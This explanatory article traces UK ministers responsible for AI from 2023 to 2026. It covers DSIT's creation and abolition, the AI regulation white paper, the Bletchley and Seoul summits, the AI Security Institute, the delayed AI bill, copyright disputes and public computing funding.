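# UK technology secretaries and AI ministers, 2023 to 2026

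## The posts, the people who held them, and where responsibility for AI lay

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the British ministry responsible for AI policy from February 2023 to July 2026. The Conservatives Michelle Donelan and Chloe Smith headed it before the general election of July 2024, and Labour's Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall headed it afterwards. Each had a junior minister whose job title included AI. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and divided its AI work between an enlarged business department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Kanishka Narayan, who works in both, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet.

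All these ministers had to consider whether the law should put duties on AI companies, how far the government itself should test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and how Britain should get economic growth from AI, particularly when developers want to train models on copyrighted work without asking the owners.

### How DSIT began

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created DSIT on 7 February 2023. It took science and innovation from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and the digital portfolio from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), according to the encyclopedia article *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Donelan had been culture secretary until that morning, and she kept responsibility for digital policy when she moved. Sunak's office argued that a single department would be better at turning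 inventions into things people could use, according to Research Professional News' *Rishi Sunak splits up business department*. The change also gave science and technology their own seat in cabinet. The same reshuffle created a separate energy department under Grant Shapps and a combined Department for Business and Trade under Kemi Badenoch, as the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Science and innovation Department created* explains.

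### What a minister can decide

British departments have three ranks of minister. The secretary of state runs the department, sits in cabinet and answers to Parliament for everything the department does. Ministers of state (the middle rank) and parliamentary under-secretaries (the lowest) each look after part of the work. Most legal powers belong to the secretary of state, and junior ministers use them on his or her behalf. A junior minister can approve routine decisions, take a bill through its committee stage and speak for the government in a debate, but refers anything costly or contested to the secretary of state.

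Viscount Camrose was Minister for AI and Intellectual Property from March 2023, but his AI role was more modest than the title suggests. IAPP's *The Viscount Camrose*, a profile from a privacy professionals' association, gives his AI duty as supporting delivery of the government's AI programme in the House of Lords. Donelan sat in the Commons, so the department needed another minister to answer for it in the Lords.

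Secretaries of state have limited power too. The prime minister chooses ministers and decides which department does what, and can change either very quickly. Starmer moved responsibility for public sector cyber-security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT with immediate effect through a written statement, *Machinery of Government* (2025). The Treasury sets budgets. In the 2025 Spending Review, DSIT and the business department identified combined savings of £107 million a year by 2028-29, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026). DSIT spent £15.5 billion in 2025-26, but the secretary of state had less discretion than that total suggests because 64% of it was spent by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that funds research.

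Parliament matters most for the first of the three questions. To put binding duties on AI companies, a technology secretary needs agreement from cabinet colleagues, a slot in the government's legislative programme and a majority in both Houses. A new copyright exception for AI training also requires a change in the law. Testing is much easier to start, because ministers can set up a team inside their own department with money they already have, provided that companies agree to give it access to their models.

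### Who held the posts

The dates below come from the GOV.UK biographies of Michelle Donelan, Viscount Camrose, Chloe Smith, Peter Kyle, Lord Vallance, Feryal Clark, Liz Kendall and Kanishka Narayan, except Clark's leaving date, which comes from UK Parliament's record of her career.

| Minister | Rank | Title | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle Donelan | Secretary of state | Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | 7 February 2023 to 5 July 2024 (on leave 28 April to 20 July 2023) |
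| Viscount Camrose | Parliamentary under-secretary | Minister for AI and Intellectual Property | 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024 |
| Chloe Smith | Secretary of state | Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (maternity cover) | 28 April to 20 July 2023 |
| Peter Kyle | Secretary of state | Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025 |
| Lord Vallance | Minister of state | Minister for Science; from 6 September 2025, Minister for Science, Innovation, Research and Nuclear (jointly with the energy department) | 5 July 2024 to July 2026 |
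| Feryal Clark | Parliamentary under-secretary | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government | 9 July 2024 to 7 September 2025 |
| Liz Kendall | Secretary of state | Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | 5 September 2025 to 20 July 2026 |
| Kanishka Narayan | Parliamentary under-secretary | Minister for AI and Online Safety | 7 September 2025 to 20 July 2026 |
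| Kanishka Narayan | Minister of state | Minister for Artificial Intelligence (Cabinet Office and business department) | From 20 July 2026 |

Donelan remained a minister during her maternity leave, while Smith ran the department. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page for Donelan lists three consecutive entries at DSIT, the second as "Minister on Leave".

GOV.UK gives Vallance's last day as 22 July 2026, but UK Parliament's *Lord Vallance of Balham* gives 20 July. Press accounts of that week contain larger errors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, gave Burnham's first day as 21 July and described DSIT as less than two years old. But Burnham made his first cabinet appointments on 20 July, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), and DSIT was nearly three and a half years old by then.

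### What DSIT controlled

The official description of the top job hardly mentioned AI in the job's first months. The GOV.UK page for Smith's post, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (maternity cover)*, lists the Online Safety Bill, the research budget and even the government's shares in the satellite company OneWeb, but not AI, which presumably came under "oversight of science and technology" and "regulation".

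The AI brief was much fuller by the time Clark arrived. Her role page, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, lists AI regulation, "AI opportunities" and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models and grew out of a team set up under Donelan. It also lists the Intellectual Property Office, which advises on copyright. For the first time, one junior minister had some responsibility for all three questions. Narayan's first post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, kept AISI, AI opportunities and intellectual property, and added semiconductors and online safety. His listed duties do not include AI regulation, which on paper left Kendall responsible for any AI law.

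Labour also made DSIT responsible for the government's own use of technology. In July 2024 it moved three units there from the Cabinet Office: the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and runs services such as GOV.UK; the Central Digital and Data Office; and the Incubator for AI. UKAuthority's *Feryal Clark takes ministerial role for AI and digital government* reported the move along with Clark's appointment. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's top civil servant, told UK Parliament that she and her counterpart at DSIT had learned of Labour's interest in a change during pre-election talks with the party. Oversight passed to DSIT on 1 September 2024. Written evidence to UK Parliament explained that Britain would not get the full benefit of technology "without government leading by example". In January 2025 the merged units took the GDS name, according to UKAuthority's *Interview with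 Feryal Clark, Minister for AI and Digital Government*.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later found that shifting priorities and delays from the 2024 move had "hamstrung" the government's digital plans. Trendall (2026) reported in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* that the committee thought the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre from the start. The committee still advised against moving the units back, since another upheaval at that stage of the parliament seemed unrealistic, but Burnham's government went ahead with a larger reorganisation.

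### The break-up of July 2026

Burnham's first appointments, on 20 July 2026, included no technology secretary. The government set out the new structure the next day. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, listed which responsibilities were moving where.

AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, under Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. AISI went specifically to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister directly.

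Science and innovation went to the Department for Business and Trade, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), under Jonathan Reynolds. UKRI and the Sovereign AI Fund moved there too, according to City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'*. An expanded DCMS under Lisa Nandy took on online safety, telecoms and GDS, as well as digital identity policy from the Cabinet Office. Ian Murray, a minister of state at DCMS, took on responsibilities including digital transformation and digital inclusion, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

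This looks much like a return to 2022, with science back in the business department and digital policy back with culture. The exceptions are GDS and AI. GDS was long based in the Cabinet Office, and its arrival at DCMS surprised many observers, as Trendall noted. A good part of the responsibility for AI went to the centre of government.

Narayan's GOV.UK page divides his portfolio between BIST and the Cabinet Office. The BIST list is longer and includes "AI policy", AI Growth Zones (areas the government has picked for data centres), the computing resource for public AI research, semiconductors, Sovereign AI and the adoption of AI across the economy. The Cabinet Office list has "AI strategy", the AI Taskforce, AISI, public sector adoption and an AI Economics Institute run jointly with the Treasury. The page doesn't explain where "AI strategy" ends and "AI policy" begins, and a future AI bill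 could plausibly fall under either.

Narayan also lost responsibility for copyright. CITMA's *Government announces new IP Minister* (2026) reported in August that Chris McDonald, a minister of state working across BIST and the health department, had taken over intellectual property. Since then, any decision about training AI on protected works has involved at least two ministers.

### The AI Taskforce

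The AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government, directs the government's AI strategy, makes sure departments carry it out and leads on AI adoption across the public sector. It is unrelated to the Foundation Model Taskforce of 2023, which became AISI.

Narayan leads the Taskforce, and Vallance, who had just stepped down as science minister, chairs it. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the unit reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and the country's most senior civil servant. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce sits with Haigh, a secretary of state, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but Narayan does the other half of his job for Reynolds.

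The government's model is the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which the Cabinet Office says succeeded because it was an empowered unit with "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". Vallance, the chair, has that kind of access, but the unit's staff report to two other people. This may work well if Narayan and Vallance agree. If they disagree, Vallance can go directly to Burnham, while Narayan, as minister, has to defend the result in Parliament.

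The Cabinet Office also announced that AI would be at the centre of government "for the first time". That is fair for AI strategy, but AI had been in the portfolio of a full cabinet minister since February 2023, when Donelan took charge of DSIT. Narayan's job is entirely about AI, but he does not have a department of his own, with its budget and legal powers, as Donelan, Kyle and Kendall did.

### Reasons and objections

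The government argued that technology is part of every sector and should not have a ministry to itself. The Cabinet Office said technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", and Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, made the same argument in the Lords. Reynolds told the BBC that combining research with business and trade would help Britain make money from its discoveries.

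City AM reported a different explanation. People familiar with the discussions told the paper that the idea began inside the Cabinet Office, and Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, said it "came from the cabinet secretary". He added that officials at the centre had resented losing the digital units in 2024. This account rests on one named critic and unnamed sources, and Downing Street declined to comment. It also fits poorly with what happened, because GDS, the largest of those units, did not go back to the Cabinet Office.

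Before Burnham took office, two technology trade bodies, techUK and the Startup Coalition, wrote to him that abolishing DSIT was "the wrong change at the wrong time". In the letter, carried by Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, they argued that DSIT gave companies "a single front door" and that breaking it up would slow the work of AISI, among others. Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, later told City AM that abolition was clearly bad but that Narayan was the person best placed to make up for it.

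In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones asked what the abolition would mean for AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund, GDS and UKRI (Lords Whips, *Oral Questions*, 2026). One peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time", and another warned that twelve months is a very long time in AI.

The Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, was more guarded. In its *Changes to government science department*, its president, Paul Nurse, did not oppose the merger but wanted a guarantee that science would be "in no way a junior partner" in the new department. Money is unlikely to be the problem, at least at first. The National Audit Office's figures show DSIT spending £15.5 billion in 2025-26, against £2.7 billion at the business department. Ministers' attention is scarcer, as the auditors' list of what BIST has to manage includes Post Office compensation, the steel industry and employment reform.

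Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, thought spreading technology across government had merit but worried about what would happen in practice. Two weeks after the announcement, the only detailed list of where DSIT's teams were going had appeared in the press, and ministers had not confirmed it. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reports that she wrote to Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy to ask whether the list was right, when the transfers would finish, and whether online safety and digital infrastructure would still have dedicated ministers. She wanted answers by 21 August. The Business and Trade Committee had already asked Reynolds about budgets and portfolios on 22 July, in its *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026). The Lords Science and Technology Committee published its own letter to him, *Letter from Lord Mair to Rt Hon. Jonathan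 Reynolds MP* (Mair, 2026), on 2 September.

On 8 September, eighteen days after Onwurah's deadline, the three secretaries of state sent her committee a joint letter about the changes. A week later the committee took evidence from six witnesses. Those listed in UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* include Hallas, Nurse, Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute, and Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works.

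The critics' best evidence is still the 2024 move, which was much smaller and, the committee found, delayed the government's digital plans. That finding is about GDS and is weak evidence about AISI, which already existed and had a defined job when it moved in 2026. In November the National Audit Office was still advising BIST to track the costs and benefits of the change.

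## Michelle Donelan, Chloe Smith and Viscount Camrose, 2023 to 2024

Donelan published her AI policy on 29 March 2023, seven weeks after DSIT opened. The UK government's white paper (a formal statement of its plans), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), proposed no immediate law and no new regulator. Ministers had outlined the approach in a 2022 policy paper, before the department existed, and Camrose had been AI minister for only three weeks when the white paper was published. He later credited the AI Council, a group of outside advisers that the government disbanded in 2023, with an essential part in the work, according to the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

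### Five principles and no new law

Donelan asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own sectors: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

She reasoned that risk depends on use. A chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice, and she thought the regulators who already knew each sector were best placed to judge those risks. She also argued that legislating too early would burden businesses.

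Ministers expected to pass a modest law eventually. Once regulators had tried out the principles, the law would require them to "have due regard" to those principles, unless the voluntary approach was already working. It would have placed no new obligations on AI developers.

### Vallance's review of digital regulation

The white paper drew on a review by Vallance, who was then the government's chief scientific adviser and not yet a politician. In his *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), Vallance counted more than ten regulators with digital technologies in their remit, often with overlapping mandates. After talking to industry, he concluded that Britain had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places to build "foundational AI companies". Industry also told him that regulating too early was the greater danger, and he advised ministers against it.

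Vallance wanted an AI sandbox within six months, where companies could try out products on real customers while regulators relaxed some rules and watched closely. In *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), ministers accepted all his recommendations, including this one. A year later, when a private bill proposed sandboxes, Camrose pointed instead to the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service from four regulators that was due to open in May 2024. Vallance had listed advice services as something to run alongside a sandbox.

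Vallance also asked ministers to settle how copyright applies to generative AI. He wanted to let developers use text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works) for any purpose, including on publicly available copyrighted material, and to enforce copyright against what the models produced. The government said it accepted this too, but instead promised a code of practice under which AI companies could expect rights holders to offer them a reasonable licence.

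### The taskforce and Smith's three months

On 24 April 2023 Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI systems that developers train on huge amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. The taskforce was at first meant mainly to help the economy. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services expected within six months. Donelan did call safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop", but her reason was that businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust.

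Smith took over four days later. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and Smith hosted a roundtable with senior people from the industry. At the end of the month hundreds of AI experts signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On 7 June, the day before he met President Biden at the White House, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety (UK government, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*).

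Ian Hogarth was appointed chair of the taskforce on 18 June. He was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research in the run-up to the summit his priority, a change from the priority announced in April. By then, AI companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

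Smith's own part in this is hard to separate from Sunak's, because Hogarth reported to both of them and Sunak had announced the summit himself. In her statement on the appointment, Smith promised responsible development and economic growth, which was close to what Donelan had said in April.

### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Sunak explained the new emphasis on 26 October 2023 in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he also said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it made little sense to write laws for something the government did not yet understand. Instead, the government would build its own ability to test models, in a new AI Safety Institute.

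The taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce for a few months before it took its third name, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and kept the same abbreviation. Camrose told the Lords committee that AISI had three purposes: to evaluate frontier models, to carry out and support safety research, and to exchange information in Britain and abroad. He put its budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total, provided that it kept proving its worth.

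The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding promise to work together on the risks of frontier AI. Leading developers agreed, also without binding force, to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. The summit also started an international report on the science of AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

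The summit was Sunak's project more than DSIT's. He announced it and defended the invitation to China, and the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists Matt Clifford as his representative for it. Sunak also announced AISI. The taskforce was a joint project with his technology secretaries. Donelan was responsible for the white paper and the response to its consultation. Before the summit she asked AI companies to publish their safety policies, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others did. Camrose spoke for the policy in the Lords and handled much of the argument over copyright. The prime minister therefore led on testing, while the department kept regulation and copyright, although Sunak had publicly ruled out an early law.

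Camrose acknowledged that the government had shifted since March to what the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, called "safety first". He said the white paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but its content had not.

### Camrose's case against an early law

Camrose spent much of November 2023 explaining why Britain would not legislate on AI yet. Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. At a Financial Times conference, Camrose ruled out new AI laws in the "short term" and warned that hasty ones might not make anyone safer, as UKTN's *UK will not regulate AI in the 'short term'* (2023) reported.

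Camrose's main argument was that nobody knew enough about AI. He told the Lords committee that it was "fully understood by precisely nobody". In the chamber on 14 November, he cited Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who had compared regulating AI now to regulating commercial air travel in 1925. Camrose also denied that AI was unregulated, saying that data protection, human rights, competition and equality law already applied to it (Hansard, 2023).

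Speed was also a consideration. PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill* reported that Camrose had said in October that AI regulation must come faster than the Online Safety Bill, which dated back to David Cameron's time as prime minister. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official in charge of AI regulation, told the Lords committee that voluntary agreements let AISI start work immediately instead of waiting for Parliament.

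Not yet knowing what rules are needed is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a simple duty to let the government test a model. Camrose himself proposed testing as the way to find out what rules were needed.

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, objected that British companies would follow American and European rules anyway to sell in those markets, so Britain would end up with foreign regulation and none of its own. Camrose replied that British rules should fit with those of other countries, which did not really answer Browne's objection.

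### What happens if a company refuses?

The Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose what sanction a company would face for declining to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose said such a company might be breaking an existing rule. If not, its refusal would be evidence "that we need to regulate in this case and move quickly to do so". He was confident it would not come to that because the largest labs had all agreed to hand over their models, although no Chinese company had done so.

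In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had yet to provide access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, DSIT answered that its latest voluntary agreements "speak for themselves". The government had said in February that AISI's testing was under way, so the institute had some access. But ministers did not start legislating, although late or missing access to models before release was a reason to do so by the standard Camrose had set in November.

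Some critics suspected that the delay was partly because ministers did not want to upset technology companies while AISI was still negotiating for access to their models. Fairfax (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, reported this suspicion without offering evidence for it. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, praised the institute's hiring but reminded the Lords that it "is not a regulator". AISI did depend on the companies' goodwill, however, which gave ministers a reason to avoid a fight with them.

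### Lord Holmes's bill

Fairfax was speaking on 22 March 2024 in a debate on a private member's bill from another Conservative, Lord Holmes of Richmond. *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would have created a small AI authority to check whether existing regulators could regulate AI adequately and where there were gaps. The bill would also have given legal force to principles taken largely from the white paper. Companies that developed or used AI would have needed an AI responsible officer. They would also have had to label products and services that used AI, and report any third-party data or intellectual property they used in training. Ministers could have created offences and fines by regulation.

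Holmes asked what the government would know in twelve months that it did not already know. He argued that if the principles were good enough for a white paper, they should be put into law.

Camrose (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, answered most of the proposals one by one. He said a team inside DSIT could do the authority's job for now, and that it was too soon to require responsible officers even at the companies with the most capable models. He argued that labelling should wait because no technology had yet proved workable at scale. He repeated that ministers expected to put a duty on regulators after a trial period.

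In the bill's last Lords debate, on 10 May, Camrose reported that regulators had published their plans for AI. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, said the government was losing the momentum that Sunak had created. Camrose disagreed and said it was better to wait for the right moment. The bill went to the Commons and fell when the parliamentary session ended later that month for the general election. By then Labour was promising its own binding rules.

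As Holmes described it, his bill was mostly about how organisations use AI. It contained little about testing the most capable models before release, so it would not have solved the problem of access to frontier models.

### February 2024: binding rules, but later

By then the government had moved some way towards its critics. On 6 February 2024 Donelan published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to the consultation. The government kept the five principles and still put no legal duty on regulators. But it accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country", and made the case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

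The reasoning went against an important part of the white paper. Regulating by use works when each use has a regulator. A general-purpose model has too many uses to fit within any one regulator's remit, and a single flaw can cause harm in several sectors at once. The law can also hold the wrong company responsible. In the government's hypothetical example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a biased model from abroad. When the tool unfairly rejects a candidate, equality law tends to hold the accountancy firm liable, even though it can do little about the model.

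Camrose had said in November that binding requirements would "inevitably" come at some point, so the response changed the government's position less than it appeared to. It set no date for legislation. Ministers would legislate when they were confident it was right, and would meanwhile consult experts on questions such as liability and the open release of powerful models. Camrose promised an update later in 2024, but the election came before he gave one.

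The response came with more than £100 million, mostly for research. Nine new AI research hubs received £80 million, and regulators received £10 million to build their expertise. About 20 people at DSIT worked on AI in February 2023, and more than 160 did by the end of the year, including AISI's staff.

### Growth and the failed copyright code

Ministers tried to promote growth mainly by funding computing power. During 2023 the government committed more than £1.5 billion to public supercomputers, including an exascale machine (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second) and a computing resource for AI researchers. Camrose told the Lords committee that this would also let the government acquire its own large language model one day, though he wanted evidence that such a model was worth having.

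Copyright was a harder issue. Mishcon de Reya's *Pro-innovation regulation of digital technologies* explains that in 2022 the government had announced a broad exception that would have let anyone mine copyrighted works for commercial purposes, but said it would reconsider after protests from the creative industries. The code of practice was meant to settle the dispute by agreement. The Intellectual Property Office brought AI companies and rights holders together to write it, with a deadline of summer 2023.

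They missed it. Camrose told the Lords in November that progress was slow, and two weeks later told the committee that both sides had asked for more time. The two sides did not even agree on what the law allowed. Rights holders believed AI companies were infringing copyright on a massive scale, and the companies believed they weren't infringing it. Camrose thought that copying a protected work without permission or an exception was infringement, but he would not commit the government to a formal statement of the law because the answer could vary from model to model.

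Camrose was reluctant to legislate because developers could train their models in another country. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, pointed out that people could have said the same about any other kind of copyright infringement, and Parliament had legislated anyway. He called this "an absolutely fair point" but said AI made moving abroad much easier and cheaper.

In February 2024 the government admitted that the group would not be able to agree a code. It had warned in March 2023 that legislation might follow if the group failed, but it now promised more talks, this time led by ministers from DSIT and the culture department. It also said it would look at ways to make developers more open about their training data. When Donelan and Camrose left office in July, neither side had the certainty that Vallance had called urgent sixteen months earlier.

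### Donelan's libel settlement

Donelan's relations with researchers had meanwhile suffered over UKRI's new equality and diversity advisory group. On 28 October 2023, four days before the Bletchley summit, she published a letter to UKRI on X accusing two academics in the group of sharing extremist views. UKRI suspended the group, and some researchers gave up roles at the agency in protest. UKRI's investigation then cleared the members.

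One of the two, Kate Sang of Heriot-Watt University, sued for libel. In March 2024 Donelan withdrew the allegation and DSIT paid Sang £15,000. Legal fees took the public cost to more than £34,000. Labour called on Donelan to repay the money, and the main lecturers' union called on her to resign. She stayed in office, but many academics now believed that the minister in charge of the research budget had used her position to attack two of their colleagues without checking the facts. There is no sign that the affair changed her AI policy.

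### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 they announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI* lists the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, Mistral AI and xAI. Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates also signed, so the commitments included companies from outside the mainly American group that had agreed to testing at Bletchley.

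Each company promised to publish a framework for managing the risks of its frontier models, if it had not already done so, and to make clear who was accountable. The companies also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

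The Seoul commitments went further than the Bletchley agreement, which covered letting governments test models and did not commit anyone to stop developing them. But each company would write its own framework, and no government could penalise a company for ignoring it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had signed by February 2025.

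Donelan called Seoul the start of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda", according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. The government offered up to £8.5 million for research into protecting society from AI risks. Sunak called the general election on 22 May, the day after the companies signed.

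## Peter Kyle, Feryal Clark and Lord Vallance, from July 2024

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. Donelan had accepted in February that such rules would come eventually.

Kyle had been more specific as shadow science secretary, when he said Labour would make developers report plans to train models above a certain capability, test those models under independent oversight and protect them with tight information security. In February 2024 he also promised a statutory code requiring companies to share their testing data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

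### The AI bill, from manifesto to September 2025

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new government set out its legislative programme. On AI, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names a bill beside most of the promised laws, including one for a football regulator, but not beside the AI law. Nover, in *From Sunak to Starmer*, reported that an AI bill had been pulled at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. Bird & Bird noted that the background notes didn't explain what the law would contain either.

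In September, Clark told the Labour conference that she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" to clarify the use of copyrighted material. Taylor Wessing, in *New UK government new AI legislation* (2024), took this as a hint that the law could cover much more than the safety of frontier models.

Kyle gave peers a narrower account of the bill on 5 November, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024). He said it would put the voluntary code on a statutory footing, so that companies had to hand over models for testing before release. It would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers and a long-term future.

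The next day he told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate within a year. Reports differed on the deadline. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, quoting a press report of the event, said the bill would go to MPs in the current parliament, which could last until 2029. Tech Monitor reported that it would go to them in the current parliamentary session, which would end much sooner.

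Vallance took a softer line in the Lords on 21 November. He confirmed the bill, promised extensive consultation on it, and said it would deal with "systems that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today". But when peers asked about mandatory safety testing, he said the voluntary model was "the correct one", according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). That is hard to reconcile with what Kyle had told a Lords committee sixteen days earlier.

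On 3 December Kyle assured MPs that he was "not changing the voluntary code itself". The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) records him stressing that the bill would not change the level of regulation. Hersey (2024) highlighted the same assurance for regulatory specialists in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*.

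By then little remained of the duties Kyle had described in opposition. The bill could still have been useful, since some companies had been slow to give AISI access before release and a legal duty would have dealt with that. But the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul were separate, so there was no single code to copy into law. Ministers would have had to decide which models the bill covered, what access AISI could demand and what happened to a company that refused, but they never published answers to these questions.

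Ministers were first expected to introduce the bill by the end of 2024. By March 2025 it was expected in the summer, "if at all", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). Lord Holmes reintroduced his own bill that month to revive the debate. In June the Guardian reported that ministers now wanted a broader bill covering copyright as well as safety, and would wait for the next parliamentary session. Kyle left DSIT on 5 September without publishing a bill or the consultation Vallance had promised. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill either (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

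### The shelved computing projects

Kyle's first big decision on growth came at the start of August 2024, when DSIT shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative computing plans, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The cut included £800 million for the exascale supercomputer at Edinburgh University and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which provides public computing power for AI researchers. DSIT kept another £300 million that was already in place for the resource, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

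Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation 'is science's HS2 moment'* (2024).

Kyle denied cutting anything. He told the Lords committee that previous prime ministers and chancellors had announced projects without the Treasury giving DSIT any money for them, and that nobody had been able to show him a departmental document confirming the funding. He said he could have taken the money from the rest of his budget or kept talking about an unfunded machine.

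His defence is reasonable as an account of DSIT's budget, but it did little to help Edinburgh, which had relied on a public promise from the government. The £1.3 billion figure also overstates the loss to AI research. Vallance warned peers not to confuse exascale computing with AI computing, which needs a different kind of machine. The £500 million was the more direct loss to AI.

Two machines for AI research, in Bristol and Cambridge, went ahead, and Vallance said they would expand the country's capacity thirtyfold. The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, has more than 5,500 Nvidia chips.

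In June 2025, the government revived plans for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, promising up to £750 million for a new national machine. This was close to the sum Kyle had said did not exist, but this time the money was part of a spending review.

### Clifford's action plan

In his first week Kyle commissioned a plan for AI and growth from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit. Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. The government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, contains his 50 recommendations. Ministers agreed with all of them, some only in part, according to a summary of the same title by BCS, the professional body for computing.

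The government's response, also called *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, set a main target of expanding "sovereign" public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. It also promised to start work on a supercomputing facility that would double the AI Research Resource. According to SCL, a technology law association, the government also extended the life of Archer2, Edinburgh's existing scientific supercomputer, to November 2026.

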